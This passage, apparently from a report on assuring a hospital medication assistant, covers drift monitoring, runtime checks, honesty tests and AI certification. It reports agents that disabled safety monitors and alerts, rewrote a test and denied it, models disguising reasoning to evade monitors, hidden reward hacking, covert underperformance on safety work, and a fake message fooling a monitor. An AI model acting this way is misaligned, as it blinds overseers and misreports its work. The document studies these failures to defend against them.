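If only the inputs have changed, old test results can still be used to predict the new failure rate. In the earlier example, the assistant failed in 1% of conversations with patients who were dizzy or in pain, and these made up 2% of all conversations. If it failed in 0.05% of the rest, the overall failure rate was about 0.07%. If conversations with such patients now make up 10% of the total, the predicted rate is 0.145%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods commonly assume that the relation between inputs and correct answers has not changed. That assumption is false after a change in dosing advice.

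### A test that staff can check every day

To find out whether answers have got worse, the hospital needs people to judge them. Suppose it draws 1,000 conversations a day at random from those the robustness claim covers, and pharmacists mark each one as a failure or not. The claim allows a failure rate of 0.1%, and the hospital wants an alarm if the rate doubles to 0.2%.

The hospital can keep a running score that starts at 1. Each failure multiplies the score by 2, because a failure is twice as likely at a failure rate of 0.2% as at 0.1%. Each conversation without a failure multiplies it by 0.998/0.999, slightly less than 1, because such conversations are slightly less likely at the higher rate. The hospital raises an alarm if the score ever reaches 20.

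If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, the average multiplier is

0.001 × 2 + 0.999 × (0.998/0.999) = 0.002 + 0.998 = 1

The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 ends with £1 on average, whatever rule he uses to decide when to stop. If more than one gambler in 20 reached £20 and stopped there, the average would be above £1, which is impossible in a fair game. So the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring runs and however often staff look at the score. If the true rate is below 0.1%, the chance is smaller. Statisticians call such a score a test supermartingale.

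*Who Drifted* (2026), a study of AI products that other AI models grade continuously, shows why such a guarantee is needed. In its tests, a rival procedure raised false alarms in 75% of runs on data in which nothing changed.

If the true rate is 0.2%, the score tends to grow. On a logarithmic scale, each failure adds 0.693 and each other conversation subtracts about 0.0010015, so the average gain per review is

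0.002 × 0.693 − 0.998 × 0.0010015 ≈ 0.000387

The alarm level of 20 is about 3.0 on this scale, so reaching it takes about 3.0 ÷ 0.000387, or 7,700 reviews. The final failure usually pushes the score above 20 rather than exactly to it, which raises the average to about 8,400. By either figure, the alarm takes about eight days.

The test often misses small increases. At a true rate of 0.12%, which breaks the claim, the score tends to shrink, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is about one in five at most. The test also reacts slowly after a long period of good performance. After 30 days at 0.1%, a typical score is about 0.0001, and if the rate then doubles, the score takes about another month to reach 20. The hospital could start a new score on the first of each month, but it would then have a 5% chance of a false alarm every month.

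All of this assumes the pharmacists' verdicts are correct. If they wrongly mark one safe conversation in 1,000 as a failure, an assistant that fails at the permitted 0.1% will appear to fail at 0.2%, and the alarm will probably sound in about eight days. If they miss half the real failures, a true rate of 0.2% will look like 0.1%, and the alarm will probably never sound. The conversations must also be drawn at random, and the verdicts must arrive promptly. At three minutes each, 1,000 reviews a day take 50 hours of pharmacists' time.

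### Tests with few labels or none

Researchers have looked for ways to use fewer labels, which are correct verdicts on answers. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human labels with many verdicts from an AI judge. Suppose the judge flags 1.5% of 15,000 conversations that no person has read. Pharmacists read another 1,000 conversations and find real failures in 0.2%, while the judge flags 1.4% of them. The judge's rate is 1.2 percentage points too high in this smaller group, so the estimate for the larger group is 1.5% − 1.2%, or 0.3%. A poor judge makes this estimate less precise but need not bias it.

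Zhang and colleagues tried the method on a small language model that answered exam-style questions. At each step, one answer had a true label and 15 had none. From step 200, they gave the model questions it couldn't answer, and its average error passed the permitted level at about step 280. A test that used only the true labels raised an alarm at about step 530. The combined test was a useful but modest improvement, raising an alarm at about step 500, or 450 with a stronger judge. They usually set the allowance for false alarms at 25%, five times the hospital's.

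An AI judge can itself change, for example when its developer updates it. *Who Drifted* detects such changes by having the current judge repeatedly score a fixed set of old replies that people have already labelled. Because the replies never change, a growing gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge.

In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) use no new labels. They train a classifier whose final layer can produce many slightly different versions of its predictions. On familiar data, they record how strongly these versions can disagree with the main prediction. In use, the monitor raises an alarm if the disagreement on a new batch exceeds nearly all of the recorded values. They tested it on hospital records, among other data, with a model that predicted whether patients would die within 14 days.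 The monitor detected harmful shifts about as well as standard methods and raised few alarms over harmless ones. The hospital couldn't use this method directly, because the developer controls the inside of the assistant's model.

Such guarantees always depend on assumptions. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that if inputs and correct answers may both change in any way, more unlabelled inputs can't show which answers are now right. If two hospitals receive identical questions, one before a change in dosing advice and one after it, a test that uses only the questions must give the same result for both. Zhang and colleagues add that the assumptions behind label-free tests are difficult to validate, and in their image experiment a label-free method raised no alarm during the trial. The hospital can use such tests to decide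 which conversations pharmacists should read first, but it still needs pharmacists to check the answers.

### Runtime assurance

An alarm after eight days is no help to the patients who got bad answers in the first week, and neither are the responses to it that *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests, such as suspending one feature. Runtime assurance checks each output before it takes effect:

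1. An untrusted component, here the language model, drafts a reply.
2. Simple, trusted software checks the draft against a rule.
3. If the draft passes, the system sends it to the patient.
4. If the draft fails, or the software can't complete the check, the system sends a trusted fallback in its place.

Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex design. A complicated controller runs the machine while a simple, well-proven one stands by, and the system has to switch while the simple controller can still recover. The timing is easier for a chat assistant than for an aircraft, because a draft reply can be delayed by half a second.

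The hospital's rule might be that any dose in a reply must fall within the leaflet's range for a drug on the patient's list. If a reply breaks the rule, the system could fall back to a fixed message with the pharmacy's number. The assurance case can then rely mainly on the rule, which engineers can specify and test fully. But the fixed message is a safe fallback only if someone answers the phone. If the rule blocks 2% of replies, the system will tell 400 patients a day to call, some of them at night.

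Rules can also miss their target. "Take half of what you had yesterday" is advice about a dose and contains no number to check.

### Runtime assurance for agents

An agent's actions are easier to check than its words, because each action is a call to a named tool with stated inputs. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) describes systems such as Progent that check every call against written rules. A rule could let the hospital's assistant read the logged-in patient's record but forbid it to change anything.

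Other systems use a second AI model to judge each action. The text this model reads can deceive it. Zabolotnii illustrates this with a research deployment that halted any action its monitor scored 3 or more out of 10. When the researchers inserted a fake user message, the average score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and 12 of 30 attempts got through.

Rules about single calls have a limit too, because an agent may make a permitted call on the basis of out-of-date information. Zabolotnii's proposal, the runtime assurance contract, sets conditions for the whole task. Suppose an agent is preparing a medication order:

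- If the patient's medication list is out of date, the agent must refresh it and try again.
- A qualified clinician must then approve the order within a set time.
- If no clinician is available, the order waits or stops. Silence never counts as approval.
- If anything relevant changes after the approval, the approval lapses.

Every condition must be met before the action can proceed, however good the other results are, and "unknown" counts as a failure. Zabolotnii contrasts this with adding risk scores together. In one vendor's introductory example, the software quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be asking for someone's password scores only 0.38 if the other two probabilities are zero, so it goes through.

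Zabolotnii compared the score and the gates on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposed a change to a file. With the vendor's weights, the score let through 56 of the 63 changes that called for a block, while the gates let through none. But when he lowered the score's threshold until any single warning was enough to block a change, the score matched the gates on every case. On 124 new cases that another company's model wrote without seeing the gates, both approaches let through 35 of 79 faulty changes. Some of these 35 came from flaws in the test or lay outside what the detectors were meant to catch. Excluding such cases left 16 real misses out of 62, all caused by gaps in the detectors. All the cases were synthetic, and he makes no claim about safety in deployment.

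Researchers, companies and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 used "runtime assurance" in a broader sense, as the name of one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under this principle, an agent's accumulated memory and its actions must still satisfy the properties people validated before release. Developers should check new information before an agent stores it long-term, and keep earlier copies of the agent's memory so they can restore it. Deployers should keep sessions separate and decide when to intervene. Monitoring should run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's own reports.

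This would matter if the hospital gave the assistant a memory. The man who said he was a nurse might fail to get his higher dose on Monday, then get it on Tuesday because the assistant had stored a note that he is a nurse. Checking only Tuesday's reply would not reveal why.

### Properties that fit a rule and properties that don't

The hospital could sort what it wants from the assistant by how much of it ordinary software can check:

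| Property | What a rule can check | What escapes the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Doses are within the leaflet's range | The number, the unit and the drug | Doses expressed without numbers |
| The assistant discusses only the patient's own medicines | Names in the reply against the list | "The little white ones" |
| It doesn't answer questions about children | The age in the record | A parent asking from an adult's account |
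| It sends emergencies to the phone line | Words such as "chest pain" | "It's like an elephant sitting on me" |
| Long conversations don't wear it down | The number of turns | A short conversation that goes wrong |
| It explains clearly and doesn't flatter | Almost nothing | Almost everything |

Widening a rule doesn't solve the problem in the right-hand column. If the hospital blocks every message that contains "chest", it will turn away people with questions about antibiotics for a chest infection. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) describes this difficulty as a general one, in which overly broad constraints lead to refusals of harmless requests and overly narrow ones fail to protect people in dangerous situations. It also warns that putting a number on a property such as truthfulness or fairness can create a false sense of precision.

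The hospital can sometimes get round this by redesigning the service, as with the "record opened" line that ordinary software could print. No rule can establish that the assistant has understood a misspelt drug name, but when a patient types "hydroxalazine", ordinary software can offer her two buttons, one for hydroxyzine and one for hydralazine, each with a line about what the drug treats. The rule then forbids any reply from containing a dose until she has pressed one.

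## Honesty in use

Pressing the button for hydralazine makes clear which drug a patient means, but she still has to rely on the assistant's account of what it checked, what it found in her record and how sure it is. An honest system does not state or imply anything that its own information contradicts. People often confuse honesty with accuracy, calibration and candour.

If a hospital's leaflet contains a misprint and an assistant repeats it, the answer is inaccurate but honest. Calibration is how closely a system's accuracy matches how sure it sounds, so a well-calibrated assistant is right about 90% of the time when it says it is 90% sure. Candour means volunteering what the listener would want to know.

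Honesty and candour overlap, because an omission can imply something false. Suppose the assistant has retrieved a leaflet that warns against both ibuprofen and alcohol. If the patient asks only about ibuprofen, an answer that leaves out alcohol is correct but not very candid. If she asks "Is there anything I should avoid?" and the assistant replies "Ibuprofen", she will take that as the whole list, so the reply is dishonest.

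### A test for lies

Many tests sold as honesty tests measure accuracy, so a model that knows more looks more honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separated the two. They define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the listener to accept, and they look for lies as follows:

1. They give a model a task in which a false statement would serve somebody, such as drafting a press statement when the real figures are embarrassing.
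2. They ask the same model about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions.
3. Another model reads all the answers and notes which version of the fact each one commits to.
4. If the neutral answers disagree with one another, the model has "no belief" on the point. If the answer under pressure commits to nothing, it counts as evasion. If the model commits itself both times and the versions differ, it counts as a lie.

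The true answer matters only for scoring accuracy. Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Developers have long since replaced these models, so the rates are poor evidence about current ones, but the correlations are still a good reason not to infer honesty from exam scores. Small differences between models mean little, because the researchers checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdicts in only 86.4% of them.

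Step 2 assumes that a language model has beliefs, which is disputed. A sceptic can argue that a model produces likely text for whatever prompt it receives, so its answer to a neutral question is no better evidence of what it "really" thinks than its answer to any other prompt. Ren and colleagues acknowledge the dispute and define a model's belief as the answer it gives when it isn't under pressure, provided its answers to related questions agree. For example, a model that names Paris as the capital of France should also send a traveller who asks for the capital to Paris. This seems a reasonable working definition. It doesn't settle whether anything in the model deserves the word "belief", but a model that gives one answer to a neutral question and the opposite answer when a lie would be useful is a risk to its users either way.

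*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure that MASK uses. In one, the instructions give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user something different. Researchers then don't need the neutral questions to find out what the model believes, because the facts are in the text. The hospital can often skip those questions too, because a patient's record is in the text once the tool has returned it.

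The hospital's definition also ignores intent. If the assistant misreads a record and writes "no allergies", Ren and colleagues would call this an error, while the hospital would count it as a breach because the system's own information contradicts the reply. The patient is in equal danger whether the reply is a mistake or a lie, but the engineer fixing the fault needs to know which it was.

MASK does not measure lies of omission. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, covered these by measuring "covert actions", the deliberate withholding or distortion of information that matters to the task. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), training the o3 model to reason about a written rule against scheming cut covert actions from 13% to 0.4% across its tests. Rare but serious failures remained, and some of the improvement may have come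 from models recognising that they were being tested.

### Hard cases

The most common false alarm in checking AI systems for dishonesty is honest error. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured hallucination rates of 15% for Gemini 4 Argon and 54% for GPT-6 Astra. These rates measure error, not dishonesty. A model that invents a drug side effect may have no information that contradicts it. But if the model notes in its reasoning that it is guessing, and then presents the side effect as established in its reply, the reply is dishonest.

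Role-play is honest as long as the listener knows about it. A patient who asks the assistant to play a strict old matron won't be fooled when it claims thirty years on the wards. But if the hospital's instructions name the assistant "Nurse Anna" and a patient takes it for a person, the same claim deceives him.

Flattery is often too vague to contradict anything, and a phrase like "What a thoughtful question" does no harm. But if an AI system praises a patient's plan to stop her blood-pressure tablets when a leaflet in the conversation warns against stopping suddenly, the praise is dishonest, even though patients would probably rate it highly.

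False reports of work done are easier to recognise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two from inside OpenAI that October. In one, a researcher told an agent not to post anything in the company's Slack chat while gathering material there. The agent applied this rule to automatic safety alerts as well and had a subordinate agent empty their recipient lists. It then told the researcher only that no messages had been sent. That was probably true, but the researcher also needed to know that the lists had been emptied.

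In the other case, a GPT-6 Astra agent was moving a program to a new setup, and another agent had told it never to disable the safety monitor. Astra passed the job on with a looser instruction, the monitor disappeared, and Astra reported the work finished. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, Astra said it hadn't. OpenAI has no satisfying explanation yet for either case. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that the company cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests found higher levels of deception.

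The hardest case is an assistant that does less work than it was asked to and doesn't say so. Suppose a patient asks whether any of her twelve medicines interact, and the assistant checks only five and answers, "I found no interactions." The answer is literally true, but she will conclude that the assistant checked all twelve.

### Why live conversations are hard to judge

Whether a reply was honest depends on what the model had reason to believe when it wrote it, and the record of a live conversation seldom shows this. For example, a pharmacist who reads a transcript can judge whether an answer about a drug was wrong, but not whether the model had reason to know that.

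The hospital could ask the model the neutral question afterwards, as Ren and colleagues do. This works for stable general facts, such as whether two drugs interact. But Ren and colleagues deliberately avoided prompts that offer new evidence, because such prompts can change what a model has reason to believe. Patients offer new evidence all the time. If a patient writes "my consultant said I could double it", the assistant may honestly give a different answer from the one it gives to the neutral question. Evaluators therefore have to look for indirect signs of dishonesty.

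### Comparing claims with the log

Logs are the best evidence of whether a system is honest about its actions, and using them doesn't require a theory of belief. The hospital can extend the comparison it makes for opened records to other actions. It can check "I've sent this to the pharmacy" against the messages sent, and "I'll keep looking into it" against the tasks running.

A log would have shown that Astra's denial was false, because the change to the program was recorded. A search for false statements would have missed the agent that suppressed the alerts, because that agent made none. To catch such omissions, the hospital would have to decide in advance which actions the assistant should mention, then look for any it left out.

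The log also has to be protected from the model. The Astra migration removed the monitor and replaced the test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. Anyone who relied on that test would have seen it pass even though the monitor was gone. This problem can be avoided if separate software writes the log and the model cannot edit it or switch it off.

Logs don't show how carefully a model weighed something. If the assistant compares medicines from a list already in the conversation, the log is the same whether it considers five of them or twelve.

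### Comparing written reasoning with the answer

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, usually where the user can't see it. A second model can read both texts and flag replies that contradict the reasoning, for example a firm "yes" after "I'm not sure about this". OpenAI does this on real ChatGPT conversations. Besides the invented facts and tool results among the forecasts described earlier, Williams and colleagues measured these lapses:

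| Lapse, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have finished a task or answered a question without doing so | 256 | 259 |
| Presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244 | 247 |
| Claiming physical experiences, possessions or contacts | 49 | 35 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 16 | 8 |

The first two rates were about 1 reply in 400 and barely changed between the models. If the hospital's assistant wrote three replies per conversation and hid its uncertainty as often as GPT-5.4, it would do so about 150 times a day. Another model judged the replies, and it may miss some lapses and flag others that did not occur.

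It is less clear how much the reasoning adds. *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper on OpenAI's work, found that reading a coding agent's reasoning could be far more effective at detecting cheating than watching its actions and outputs alone, even when the reader was a weaker model. But when Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader in their test on public conversations, the average forecast error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, which could be chance. Reading the reasoning probably helps most with skilful cheating, where the output looks fine, and less with ordinary lapses in chat.

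The method works only while the model's reasoning is honest. One test of this has more than 13,000 tasks that ask a model to alter its reasoning on request, for instance by avoiding certain words. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that in early 2026, 13 models succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports later results for reasoning of medium length, in which GPT-5.5 succeeded in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. At the highest reasoning settings, some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

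OpenAI based these findings largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so they show an ability to disguise reasoning rather than a habit of doing so. OpenAI has seen no sign of reasoning encoded in innocent text. The trend is still bad for anyone who relies on such monitoring, because GPT-6.2 Astra evades it better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, as thezvi notes from OpenAI's documentation in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher quoted in the AI publication Transformer, said that monitoring of this kind has "no good substitute now".

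### What happened when training penalised the reasoning

Developers may be tempted to train a model until its reasoning looks innocent. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures on what can happen. They come from a small training run, not part of any production model, in which penalties for cheating on tasks also reached the model's written reasoning.

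Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of cheating cases in which the model did not mention the cheating rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the scoring had no access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

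If the signs in the solutions track real cheating, 1,000 cases at the start would have become 1,260 at the end, and those with no mention of cheating in the reasoning would have grown from 112 to about 459. A monitor that searched the reasoning for words about cheating would have shown a large improvement.

In a passage that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it therefore avoids training directly against its monitors. This may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with openly available models in which researchers added a common training term that discourages a model from drifting far from its original behaviour. The models learned to cheat while writing reasoning about solving the problem properly. The hospital can't inspect the training, but it can ask the developer whether anything in training scored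 the reasoning, and give the reasoning monitor less credit if the answer is yes or unclear.

### Asking the model to report its own lapses

The simplest check is to ask the model whether it was honest. Ren and colleagues found that models often acknowledged their lies when asked afterwards. Yet Astra denied removing the monitor, and the models in UK AISI's experiments did not consistently admit to attempted cheating. MASK includes a kind of pressure that tests whether a model stands by a falsehood it has already told.

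An admission therefore deserves more weight than a denial. If the assistant admits that it gave a dose without checking the leaflet, a pharmacist should look, because checking a false confession takes only a few minutes. If the assistant admits half of its lapses, a denial only halves the chance that one occurred, for example from 1 in 1,000 conversations to about 1 in 2,000. The hospital might have achieved the same reduction by reading a few transcripts.

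The reports models volunteer have the same weakness, and the problem may be getting worse. According to thezvi, OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

### Reading the model's internal activations

While a model processes text, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, for every word. Researchers can collect activations from answers they know to be honest and from answers they know to be dishonest, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two kinds of answer apart. A probe might detect dishonesty that the model's written reasoning doesn't show, because a model can leave a plan out of that reasoning but still has to compute the answer.

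Ren and colleagues found that changing a model's internal representations partly improved its honesty. This suggests that those representations contain readable information related to honesty, though making a model more honest is a different task from detecting its dishonesty. Google includes "introspection probes" among the safeguards that run while Gemini 4 Argon is in use. OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to reading a model's reasoning, and plans to use probes to find out why its agents evaded their monitors.

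The main weakness of probes is their training examples. Researchers need answers they know to be dishonest, and the easiest way to get these is to tell a model to lie. A probe trained on such answers may detect play-acting or obedience to the instruction, and miss a model that has started bluffing about a record without being told to. Researchers can't measure how many real lapses it catches without first finding those lapses some other way. Because real lapses are rare, even a good probe would raise mostly false alarms. The hospital couldn't run a probe, because only someone with the model's weights can see the activations.

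### Matched comparisons and the GPT-6 Astra gap

When a model puts in little effort without saying so, it does less work but makes no false statement that evaluators could check. They can detect the low effort by giving the model pairs of tasks that differ only in a detail that shouldn't matter and comparing the results.

OpenAI published such a comparison in November 2026. In August, its researchers had complained that GPT-6 Astra was adding needless prerequisites to safety work, abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One project to evaluate sabotage by models stalled for days with Astra and moved quickly once the researcher switched models. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the two versions of each task used technically identical code and differed only in their names, comments and documentation, which made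 one look like research on AI safety and the other like research on AI capabilities.

Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking list under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Part of the gap could have come from open refusals, which are honest, so OpenAI removed different groups of runs and measured again:

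| Runs left out | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Explicit refusals | 5 |
| Also those whose reasoning showed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also those whose reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Most of the lost work therefore came from runs whose reasoning contained no decision to hold back. In most of the sessions that staff first noticed, OpenAI's monitors had not flagged the behaviour as misalignment. In the last row, the loss is associated with ethical doubt, but this does not prove that doubt caused it, because tasks that raise doubts may also go badly for other reasons.

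thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI's figures for everyday use. In 0.25% of employees' safety requests, Astra's reasoning showed a decision to withhold help without telling the user, against 0.11% of capabilities requests. OpenAI regards this as a possible lower bound. A monitor that relied on explicit decisions would have counted about 1 request in 400, while the matched tasks showed more than a third of the work missing. The two figures come from different tasks, so the true rate in daily work could be far from either.

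OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research or hide its abilities, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Much of the work involved tasks such as training models to evade monitors, which a cautious model might well avoid. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half, which is consistent with this explanation. The researcher Neel Nanda objects that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help. He is right as far as honesty is concerned, because even a model with a good reason to stop should not pretend to continue.

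The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results. In some tests, one of the automatic graders used at this stage scored quietly withholding work higher than either openly refusing or finishing it. OpenAI has not established whether this grader caused the increase.

The hospital could run its own matched comparison. It would send the assistant 300 questions about drug interactions, each in two versions, one of which adds that the patient is writing a complaint about the hospital. If the assistant found the dangerous interaction in 90% of the plain versions and 78% of the others, the difference would be about four times what chance typically produces. Ability can't explain such a gap, because the medicines are the same in both versions. But the method can only show a pattern across many conversations, not which patient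 got a worse answer. It also finds only differences that somebody thought to test, and OpenAI thought to test this one only after its staff had complained.

### What the hospital can claim

The hospital can now sort the assistant's possible dishonest acts by whether its log would expose them:

| Dishonest act | Would the log expose it? |
|---|---|
| "I've checked your record", when it hasn't | Yes, there is no successful opening |
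| "I've told the pharmacy", when it hasn't | Yes, there is no message |
| "Your record shows no allergies", when it lists one | Yes, if the log keeps what the tool returned, though not whether the assistant misread it |
| Leaving out a warning from a leaflet it retrieved | Partly, since a reader must judge whether the omission misled the patient |
| "I found no interactions", after considering five medicines of twelve | No, unless each comparison is a separate tool call |
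| "This is certainly safe", when it was guessing | No |
| Praising a plan that it had reason to think dangerous | No, unless the reason came from a logged document |
| "I'm sending you to a pharmacist for your own good", when the real reason is an instruction to keep chats short | No, the log holds the instruction but not the reason for the reply |

Acts in the top three rows can support a numerical claim. The hospital's existing limit of 1 false statement in 10,000 about records can also cover statements about messages and reminders, provided separate software logs those actions. Engineers can move some acts up the table. For example, if ordinary software compares every pair of medicines and the assistant only explains the result, the assistant can no longer skip seven of the pairs.

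The hospital can also make claims about certainty by assuring calibration instead of honesty. Suppose pharmacists check 3,000 randomly chosen answers that the assistant gave without hedging and find 30 wrong. The hospital can then state that between about 0.7% and 1.4% of such answers were wrong in that period. This would not show whether the assistant knew those 30 answers were wrong, but a patient deciding how far to trust a confident answer mostly needs the error rate.

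The hospital can report the results of its matched comparisons and pharmacists' reviews for flattery, withheld warnings and silent low effort, but it should not claim an upper limit on how often these happen. Nobody can currently assure the claim "The assistant is honest" for a system in use if the claim doesn't list the acts it covers.

The developer's monitoring of the model's reasoning can support these weaker statements only for the version monitored, because the next version may be better at disguising its reasoning. A check against the log works even if the model disguises its reasoning, but the hospital still has to retest the part of the check that recognises claims, because a new model may word them differently.

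## Certification that stays valid while the system runs

So far the hospital has judged its own evidence, and patients have had to trust that it judged fairly. In certification, a body other than the maker attests that something meets stated requirements. A certifier normally examines a product once, but the assistant will keep changing after it is certified.

### Certificates, licences and declarations

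Assurance means having grounds for confidence in a claim, and a certificate is an outsider's signed statement that those grounds are good enough. Either can exist without the other. A hospital might have an excellent assurance case that no outsider has read, or a certificate from a body that barely checked the evidence. A licence is permission from an authority to do something the law otherwise forbids, such as selling a new medicine, and the authority may ask for a certificate first. In a self-declaration, the maker vouches for its own product and is legally responsible for the statement.

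EU law uses "conformity assessment", a wider term than "certification". *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the legal term covers checks on products, processes, services, systems, people and organisations. The maker may do the assessment itself. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 43* of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and education, need only "internal control" with no outside body. A hiring tool may therefore pass its conformity assessment when only its maker has checked it.

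### What the certifier signed for

A certificate can cover four different things, and each stops applying for a different reason:

| Covered | At the hospital | When the certificate stops applying |
|---|---|---|
| A version | The model, instructions and record tool in the release file | Someone changes a listed part |
| A set of conditions | Adults who write in English through the chat window | A conversation falls outside them |
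| A period | 1 July to 30 September | The period ends, even if nothing has changed |
| The maker's process | How the hospital tests and approves changes | The hospital stops following the process |

A certificate for a specific version gives patients the most information, but it lapses easily, possibly without the hospital noticing. A certificate for a process remains valid after every update because it doesn't describe a particular version, but for the same reason it gives patients little information about any particular answer they will receive.

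### How aircraft, medical devices and cars keep their approval

Aviation regulators certify both the design of an aircraft type and each individual aircraft. In the United States, an aircraft's standard airworthiness certificate has no expiry date and stays valid as long as the owner maintains and alters the aircraft according to the rules. European aircraft also need a regular airworthiness review. Manufacturers must report certain failures to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). If a dangerous fault in one aircraft probably exists in others of the same design, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive requiring owners to inspect, repair or restrict those aircraft. A certificate can stay valid through many changes because the owner is responsible for having the aircraft checked and the regulator can ground it.

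Even this system can respond too weakly, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Reporting worked after the first crash, in October 2018, but the FAA's response nine days later was only to order airlines to revise their flight manuals. A second aircraft crashed the following March, and three days later the FAA grounded the type for 20 months. The two crashes killed 346 people.

A maker of medical AI may need new approval each time it improves its software. Since December 2022, American law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the plan should describe the changes the maker intends, the methods and pass marks for testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Changes that follow the approved plan need no new submission.

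The hospital could write the same kind of plan for new leaflets or reworded instructions, but not for the model itself unless the developer told it what changes to expect.

American car manufacturers declare for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, without prior approval from the government. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and a June 2025 amendment set a five-day deadline for serious ones. The agency can investigate and seek a recall, but it has no certificate to suspend. The EU approves vehicle types before sale and also requires makers of fully automated vehicles to report on their safety in service. Crash reports, like other incident reports, are not enough to calculate a rate, which also requires a count of the miles driven.

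### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include systems for listed uses, such as hiring, and AI in products that already need an outside assessment under EU product law. An assistant that reads a patient's record and advises on doses would probably count as a medical device, and so could fall into the second group. The hospital may also be the system's "provider", the party with most of the duties, because the definition reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page includes an organisation that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name.

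An outside assessor is usually a notified body, a certifier that a government has designated. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 44*, a notified body's certificates last at most five years for AI in regulated products and four for the listed uses. The body must suspend, withdraw or restrict a certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider doesn't fix it in time. Four successive ChatGPT models came out between August 2025 and March 2026. At that pace, about 25 models would come out during a five-year certificate.

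The EU AI Act gives providers two duties that are meant to cover the years between assessments. The European Commission's text of *Article 72* requires them to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, so that they can evaluate its "continuous compliance". Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents within 15 days, within 10 if someone has died, and within two for the most serious disruptions, such as those to critical infrastructure. Providers may not alter the system in ways that could obscure the cause until they have told the authorities. For medical devices, reports under the Act cover only breaches of fundamental-rights law, and injuries are reported through the system for devices.

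Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains that this is a change the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

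Ordinary updates are harder to classify. CERRE finds that when a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a hiring tool with a newer one and the tool's accuracy changes a lot, the classification depends on what the first assessment anticipated. This gives providers a reason to describe future changes broadly. The hospital's instruction to keep answers short is also hard to classify, because it adds no new ability but could make the assistant skip the question that keeps it from guessing a drug.

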